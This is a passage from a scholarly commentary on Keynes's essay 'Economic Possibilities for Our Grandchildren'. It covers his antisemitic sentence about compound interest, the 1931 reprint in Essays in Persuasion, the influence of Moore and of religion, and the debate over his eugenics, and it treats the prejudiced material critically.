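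Keynes is making fun of compound interest, which in the first part of the essay had turned Drake's treasure into Britain's foreign investments. The tailor gets nothing out of it because he never stops letting the money compound. In Keynes's earlier calculation, British investors at least brought home half the income from their investments each year and enjoyed it.

Fitoussi objects that if purposiveness is always a vice, then investment, education and starting a business must be sins. He argues that concern for the future may be a form of altruism towards later generations. Keynes partly allows for this near the end of the essay, where he says that it will remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it has stopped being reasonable for oneself. This would justify a parent's saving for a child's schooling, but not the tailor's behaviour.

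### The sentence about Jews

Right after the passage about the tailor, Keynes writes that it is perhaps no accident that the "race" which did most to put the promise of immortality at the heart of "our religions" has also done most for compound interest, and "particularly loves this most purposive of human institutions". He does not name the Jews, but he can only mean them. Having just described purposiveness as a kind of sickness, he now attributes it to Jews, using the old stereotype of the Jewish usurer.

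The argument does not need the sentence, and Keynes's own history counts against it. In part I, it is Queen Elizabeth and the English trading companies who put compound interest to work. When Keynes condemns usury in his next paragraph, he is repeating a rule from Jewish scripture, since the Hebrew Bible forbids Israelites to charge one another interest.

Keynes had linked Jews, immortality and compound interest before. Paulovicova (2007), in *The Immoral Moral Scientist. John Maynard Keynes*, quotes his earlier description of meeting Albert Einstein in Berlin. Keynes calls Einstein a "naughty Jew boy", one of the "tender imps who have not sublimated immortality into compound interest". He contrasts these imps with other Jews, whom he compares to devils, and says that if he lived there he might turn anti-Semite. Paulovicova concludes that he repeated the clichés of his time uncritically and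 had no deeper resentment of Jews. That is hard to accept entirely, because in the same passage he complains of civilisation lying under the "ugly thumbs" of Jews with money and power.

*On John Maynard Keynes's Anti-Semitism Once Again* (Fiorito, 2015) surveys the wider argument about Keynes's attitude toward Jews. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it "club anti-Semitism", a dislike of Jewish company that fell well short of acute hostility. The economist Melvin Reder preferred "ambivalent", because Keynes had close Jewish friends. Paul Samuelson thought Keynes's record was worse than those of two other economists, Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter.

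Two people who knew Keynes defended him against the charge of anti-Semitism. In April 1963 Bertrand Russell wrote that Keynes "loathed anti-Semitism", although in a reply dated three weeks earlier Russell had said that remarks about Jews elsewhere in *Essays in Persuasion* surprised and disappointed him. Richard Kahn, a Jewish economist and Keynes's protégé, said their friendship was the best answer to the charge. Neither discussed the sentence on compound interest.

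Roy Harrod's authorised biography (1951) leaves the subject out. Weintraub (2012), in *Keynesian Historiography and the Anti-Semitism Question*, examines how Keynes scholars have dealt with the allegation but does not try to settle whether the label fits. Bibow calls the sentence "regrettable and flawed" in a footnote.

Writers disagree about whether the prejudice affected Keynes's economics. The historian Jerry Muller, quoted by Econlib (2010), says that Keynes identified deferred gratification with the quest for immortality, usury and the Jews, but finds no link to his formal theory. Econlib's reviewer sees one, because Keynes also came to blame slumps on too much saving. That seems unconvincing, because in this essay Keynes wants saving to continue for another century.

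### A hundred more years of avarice

In the age of plenty, Keynes expects people to return to the older view that avarice is a vice and the love of money detestable. They will "value ends above means", that is, prefer what is good in itself to what is merely useful. (Fitoussi reads this as saying that the ends justify the means, which is a different idea.) People will honour those who know how to enjoy the day, whom Keynes calls "the lilies of the field".

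Keynes then warns that "the time for all this is not yet". People must go on pretending for a century or more, like the witches in *Macbeth*, that foul things are fair and fair things foul, because only the foul ones are useful. Abundance depends on capital, which grows because some people save and invest far more than they will ever enjoy. Bibow notes that Keynes had defended the unequal society of prewar Europe in much the same way in 1919, arguing that it gave most of the extra income to a class that preferred investing it to spending it.

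Keynes's advice to keep up the pretence is hard to follow once he has exposed it in a weekly paper, and another century of practice might make the habits he dislikes even harder to lose. He replies that the change will be gradual and has already begun. Larger and larger groups will be free of economic necessity, until so many people are free of it that "the nature of one's duty to one's neighbour is changed". Until then, people who have enough for themselves still have a reason to work for others.

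How soon everyone gets there will depend on four things: control of population, the avoidance of wars and civil conflict, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of accumulation, which is set by the margin between production and consumption. Keynes says that the last "will easily look after itself, given the first three". If so, it is not obvious why people must go on respecting avarice for another hundred years. Perhaps he meant that accumulation would take care of itself for as long as people admired those who accumulated. Bibow warns against reading the remark as a case for leaving everything to the market, since in the *Treatise* Keynes wanted monetary policy to keep saving and investment in balance.

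Meanwhile, Keynes sees no harm in "mild preparations", such as encouraging and experimenting in the arts of life. Above all, he argues, people should not sacrifice more important things to the supposed necessities of the economic problem. He thinks that problem should be a matter for specialists, like dentistry, and that it would be splendid if economists could get themselves thought of as "humble, competent people, on a level with dentists".

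Becker and Rayo reply that the demand for economists has only grown, and that Keynes defined their subject too narrowly. They prefer Lionel Robbins's 1932 definition, which covers any choice about how to divide scarce means between competing ends. Time stays scarce no matter how rich people become, so by that definition the economic problem never ends. Keynes would have agreed that people must still decide how to spend their time, but he did not think it was a question for economists.

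## The 1931 reprint and the dispute over the essay's purpose

A year after the essay came out in the *Nation and Athenaeum*, Keynes reprinted it in *Essays in Persuasion* (1931), a selection from twelve years of his writing on public affairs. He dated the preface 8 November 1931, seven weeks after Britain left the gold standard. He thought the country was resting "in a quiet pool between two waterfalls", free to choose its policy again, but that most people had only a vague idea of what to choose.

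Keynes sorted the pieces into five books. The first three cover his campaigns of the 1920s over the peace treaty, deflation and the return to gold. The fourth is about politics. The fifth, "The Future", has only two pieces: a 1927 article called "Clissold" and the essay on grandchildren, which ends the volume.

In the preface he calls the collection "the croakings of a Cassandra", after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, and says that his prophecies had been more successful than his persuasion. A reviewer for VQR, an American quarterly, found this engaging. The same review covered a book called *Is Capitalism Doomed?*

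### A muddle that need not last

Keynes says that one thesis runs through the whole book, most clearly in its later part: the economic problem is "nothing but a frightful muddle, a transitory and an unnecessary muddle". He argues that the Western world already has the resources and the technique to make it a secondary matter, and lacks only the organisation to use them. People could then return to their "real problems", those of "life and of human relations, of creation and behaviour and religion". Kremser (2018), in *Die Ethik des John Maynard Keynes*, finds the language of this passage prophetic, almost eschatological.

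In the preface, Keynes expands the economic problem to include "the economic struggle between classes and nations" as well as the struggle for subsistence. In the essay, people must wait a century, but by November 1931 he thinks the means already exist. The two claims are compatible, because making a problem secondary is less than solving it. Still, he sounds much more impatient in the preface than in the essay, and blames bad organisation more.

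Keynes adds that there is "a subtle reason drawn from economic analysis" why faith may work in this case. If people consistently act on the optimistic hypothesis, they will tend to make it true, and if they act on the pessimistic one, they can keep themselves in want for ever. He does not explain why, but presumably he meant that firms and governments that expect good times will spend and invest, which gives other firms more business, while those that expect bad times will hold back and help to bring them about. This belief was a good reason to reprint a hopeful essay in a slump. It also gave Keynes a motive to exaggerate, so readers have some reason for caution.

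### Whether Keynes revised the essay

Keynes explains in the preface that he freely cut passages that seemed redundant or out of date, without marking the cuts, but altered nothing in what he kept. He put new footnotes in square brackets and listed the original sources at the back.

Jespersen gives a different account in *Keynes in transition*. He says Keynes included the essay "after some further editing", and later calls this a "re-writing", but he cites no evidence for either description.

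The text suggests that Keynes was telling the truth. The book was published late in 1931, but "last year" in the essay still means 1929. He also left in the mistakes in the calculation about Drake's treasure and added no new footnotes. He may have made cuts, which only a comparison with the two issues of the weekly would show.

### "Clissold"

"Clissold", Keynes's review of H. G. Wells's three-volume novel *The World of William Clissold*, first appeared in the *Nation and Athenaeum* on 22 January 1927, fourteen months before Keynes spoke at Winchester. Wells tells the story through a successful, half-scientific businessman with opinions on everything. Keynes thought the professional critics had misjudged the novel by treating it as a work of art rather than a vehicle for ideas, and he picked out two of those ideas.

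One theme is that the material world is changing faster than people's habits and beliefs, and that those in the vanguard suffer most and are less happy than their ancestors were or their descendants need be. Keynes was struck by Wells's account of the boredom of men in London's financial district. Boredom drives Clissold's father, a speculator, to megalomania and then to fraud. Keynes also worried about old age. He expected the share of people over sixty-five to nearly double once the population stopped growing, and he thought most men love money more, and creating things less, as they get older. He feared "the appalling problem of the able-bodied 'retired'", whom Wells had observed on the Riviera.

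The other idea is Clissold's "Open Conspiracy". Clissold has given up on the socialists and wants scientists and great businessmen to remake society instead. Keynes liked the plan but asked why such men would rather make money. He answered that they have "no creed whatever". Unless they are lucky enough to be scientists or artists, they fall back on money, "the grand substitute motive".

Much of part II of the essay is already here. The bored City men and the retired on the Riviera resemble the idle rich in the 1930 essay, where people also go on chasing wealth unless they can find "some plausible substitute". Keynes had therefore worked out much of his criticism of the rich and their money before he gave the first version of the essay.

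### A reply to the slump

Keynes opens the essay as an answer to pessimists, and his other writings from the time suggest he meant it. In May 1930, a month before Madrid, he told readers of the *Nation* that the slump would rank among the most acute in history and that ending it would take "a very active and determined policy". Pecchi and Piga quote the passage to show that he remained optimistic about the long term while recognizing how severe the slump was. In *The Great Slump of 1930* (1930), published in December, two months after the essay, he calls the slump one of the greatest economic catastrophes of modern history, but also a nightmare that "will pass away with the morning", because natural resources and human inventiveness are as fertile as ever. Part I of the essay makes much the same case.

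Keynes put these two pieces far apart in the volume, though. "The Great Slump of 1930" is in the second book, among the articles on deflation, and the essay is in the fifth. In the preface he describes himself as "desperately anxious to convince his audience in time", but says this applies to the first three books "rather than to the last two", where he is free to be "leisurely and philosophical". By his own account, the essay was not one of his urgent interventions. The slump also does little to explain part II, where Keynes himself dreads the prospect of success.

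Popular accounts often begin with the crash, which makes the essay look more like a product of the slump than it was. Mason's *Keynes and our grandchildren* (2014) opens with a world still reeling from the Wall Street crash. Jacobin's *Keynes's Jetpack* (2012) also starts with the slump, but explains that Keynes took an old lecture to Madrid. Kaushik Basu returned to the essay because artificial intelligence threatens jobs. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (Project Syndicate, 2024), he correctly traces it to a boys' school in 1928. He then says that Keynes encouraged readers to see the crash as a "temporary phase of maladjustment", but Keynes used those words about technological unemployment.

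### A jeu d'esprit

Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, called the essay "a provocation, a jeu d'esprit", a description Sellarès quotes with some sympathy. According to Pecchi and Piga, Skidelsky also reported that economists had generally taken it for a *divertissement*, or light entertainment.

Keynes had asked the ambassador in Madrid whether a "fanciful" paper would do. In the essay, he illustrates his points with kittens, jam and dentists, and says almost nothing about how a society would cut its working week from 48 hours to 15.

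But Keynes kept returning to the essay, and in 1931 he made its main idea the thesis of a book on serious subjects. Pecchi and Piga acknowledge that there is no direct record of how much he valued the essay, but they are convinced he was fond of its ideas. He was still drawing on them in April 1945, when he wrote to T. S. Eliot that investment was only one way to reach full employment, and that people could get the same result by consuming more or working less.

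An essay meant to provoke can still be serious. Milne (2023), in *Keynes and the Otium of the Masses*, thinks the essay was less a prediction than a polemic against treating useful things as if they had ultimate value. This reading explains the jokes better than Skidelsky's phrase does, because nearly all of them target people who make that mistake.

### Moore's ideal

The idea that some things are good in themselves and others are only useful was central to Keynes's education. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica* in 1903, during Keynes's second year as a student. Moore held that goodness is a quality people perceive directly, much as they see that something is yellow. He argued that by far the most valuable things are certain states of consciousness, roughly "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". Wealth is not one of these,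 though it may help people attain them.

In a memoir he read to old friends in 1938, Keynes said that the book's effect on them "dominated, and perhaps still dominates, everything else". He remembered their main objects in life as love, beauty and the pursuit of knowledge, with love by far the most important.

O'Donnell, in *Keynes's Political Philosophy*, argues that Keynes based his politics largely on Moore's ethics, and that Moore also influenced his picture of the ideal society. Sellarès agrees, and also thinks Keynes had Moore and the artists he admired in mind when he praised "the delightful people" who take direct enjoyment in things. In 1905 Keynes had written that the artist and the philosopher must begin in the same school, because both "must learn to perceive". Four years later he asked who would not rather be a scientist than a businessman, and an artist than a scientist.

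This reading makes sense of the essay's moral argument. If the best things in life are states of mind, a person who is always working for some later result keeps missing them, and a fifteen-hour work week would leave plenty of time for friends and pictures. But Keynes never says what "the arts of life" are. Sellarès concedes this, and infers their meaning from papers written at least twenty years before the essay and a memoir written eight years after it. His case for Moore as one of the delightful people is weak, and rests partly on a joke in the memoir that Moore could not distinguish "love and beauty and truth from the furniture".

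A talk Keynes gave to the Apostles in 1905 is better evidence. Skidelsky discusses it in *Doing good and being good*, an essay on his website. Keynes imagined a decree that it would be "good as a means that you should be bad in yourself", and asked whether he ought to submit. He clearly leaned towards refusing. "Is the obligation to do good?" he asked. "Is it not rather to be good?" The choice between doing good and being good comes straight from the young Keynes's arguments about Moore. In 1930 he put the same choice to his readers but gave the opposite answer. He told them they must honour avarice and usury for another hundred years, though these are bad in themselves, because later generations would benefit.

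### Christian sources

When Keynes describes the morals of the future, he says that people will return to "the most sure and certain principles of religion and traditional virtue" and refers to the biblical lilies of the field. He does not mention Moore. Andrews (2017) takes this religious language seriously in *Keynes and Christian socialism*. He argues that Keynes rejected religion when he was young but later embraced it in his own sense, which included working for a better world for everyone. Andrews concludes that Keynes came to hold a position close to that of the nineteenth-century Christian Socialists.

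Sellarès replies that Keynes was far from being a Christian. In the 1938 memoir, Keynes called the New Testament "a handbook for politicians" compared with the unworldliness of Moore's chapter on the ideal. But Sellarès also gives evidence that supports Andrews. In 1934 Keynes told Virginia Woolf that their generation owed a great deal to its fathers' religion. His 1902 paper on the medieval monk Bernard of Cluny quotes a poem that promises "Short toil, eternal rest" in a heaven full of white lilies.

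The two readings may be less opposed than they look. Skidelsky sees Moore's ideal as a secular form of the monk's, which put personal holiness above good works. On that view, Keynes could take his idea of the good life from Moore and describe it in biblical language without much difficulty. The preface suggests that he wanted both, since he adds "behaviour and religion" to "human relations" and "creation", which could have come from Moore.

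Andrews has also accused Keynes of inconsistency. He says Keynes expected progress to come mainly from moral improvement in writings from before and after 1930, but in the essay people get rich first and then become better. The charge is a good one, and "Clissold" supports it. Keynes says there that the men who could change society will not do it because they lack a creed, so some change of heart has to come first. In the essay, three years later, he relies on compound interest instead. The two views appear within a few pages of each other in "The Future".

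Keynes partly closes the gap with his "mild preparations" and his praise of peoples who keep up the art of life. But in the essay these affect whether people enjoy the results of growth, and growth itself does not depend on them.

### Between two theories

Jespersen argues that Keynes told readers to go on honouring avarice because, in 1930, he still believed that saving pays for investment. He therefore thought society could not yet do without its misers. In Jespersen's view, Keynes disliked this conclusion but had no theory that would let him avoid it.

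In the autumn of 1932 Keynes renamed his Cambridge lectures "A Monetary Theory of Production", and he later argued in the *General Theory* that spending determines how much an economy produces. On this view, saving follows from income instead of driving investment, and a government can move income from rich to poor without leaving the country short of capital. Jespersen adds that, on this later view, satisfying people's material wants would take twenty-five years instead of a hundred.

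Jespersen's explanation of the essay's most awkward passage is the best so far, but it oversimplifies what Keynes thought in 1930. In *A Treatise on Money*, Keynes had already attributed the early growth of capital more to high profits than to thrift, so the essay's praise of "precaution" is more old-fashioned than the economics he had just published. Jespersen also explains what Keynes was able to think in 1930, but not why he wrote the essay, since Keynes could not have intended it as a halfway stage towards a book he had not yet conceived.

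If Keynes's ideas changed between October 1930 and November 1931, the change appears in the new preface. It describes a society that already has the means to make want a secondary problem and lacks only organisation, and such a society has much less need of another century of avarice.

### Control of population

The first of the four things that Keynes says will set the pace of progress is "our power to control population". Singerman (2016), in *Keynesian Eugenics and the Goodness of the World*, begins with this phrase and argues that Keynes expected capitalism to end through effective eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. Keynes was treasurer of the Cambridge University Eugenics Society before the First World War, gave the national society's Galton Lecture in 1937 and spoke to that society again in February 1946, two months before he died.

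*John Maynard Keynes, H. G. Wells, and a Problematic Utopia* (Magness and Harrigan, 2020) traces the essay to an exchange of ideas between Keynes and Wells that began around 1926. In an article for AIER, an American free-market institute, Magness says that *The World of William Clissold* contains the same four conditions as the essay, and that Wells openly included eugenic planning. He takes Keynes's decision to print "Clissold" next to the essay as a hint of what Keynes meant.

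Magness's most striking evidence is an unpublished speech Keynes gave in the summer of 1927 at a dinner of the Malthusian League, which campaigned for birth control. Wells also spoke there. Keynes said that the battle to limit numbers was practically won in Britain, and that the population question would now become part of "the much greater problem of heredity and Eugenics". He crossed out a further line in his notes, "Quality must become the preoccupation." Magness thinks Keynes left such remarks out of the essay because the subject was too delicate for print.

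That explanation is hard to accept, because Keynes had already raised the subject in print. In *The End of Laissez-Faire* (1926) he wrote that the community would one day have to consider the "innate quality" of its future members as well as their number. In the essay he mentions only numbers, and his argument does not depend on any view about heredity.

The pairing with "Clissold" is also weak evidence, because Keynes never mentions eugenics in the review. When he discusses population, he writes about its age and the danger of leaving power with old men who love money.

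Some scholars believe that Keynes stopped fearing overpopulation in the late 1920s, a view that *The Economic Eugenicism of John Maynard Keynes* (Magness and Hernandez, 2017) describes and opposes. Even if he did, he was still interested in heredity in 1936, when he advised the American birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger to put much more emphasis on eugenics and much less on restricting numbers, as Magness reports for AIER. But he told her that this was a shift in his views, so it is risky to use the advice to interpret a sentence he had published six years earlier.
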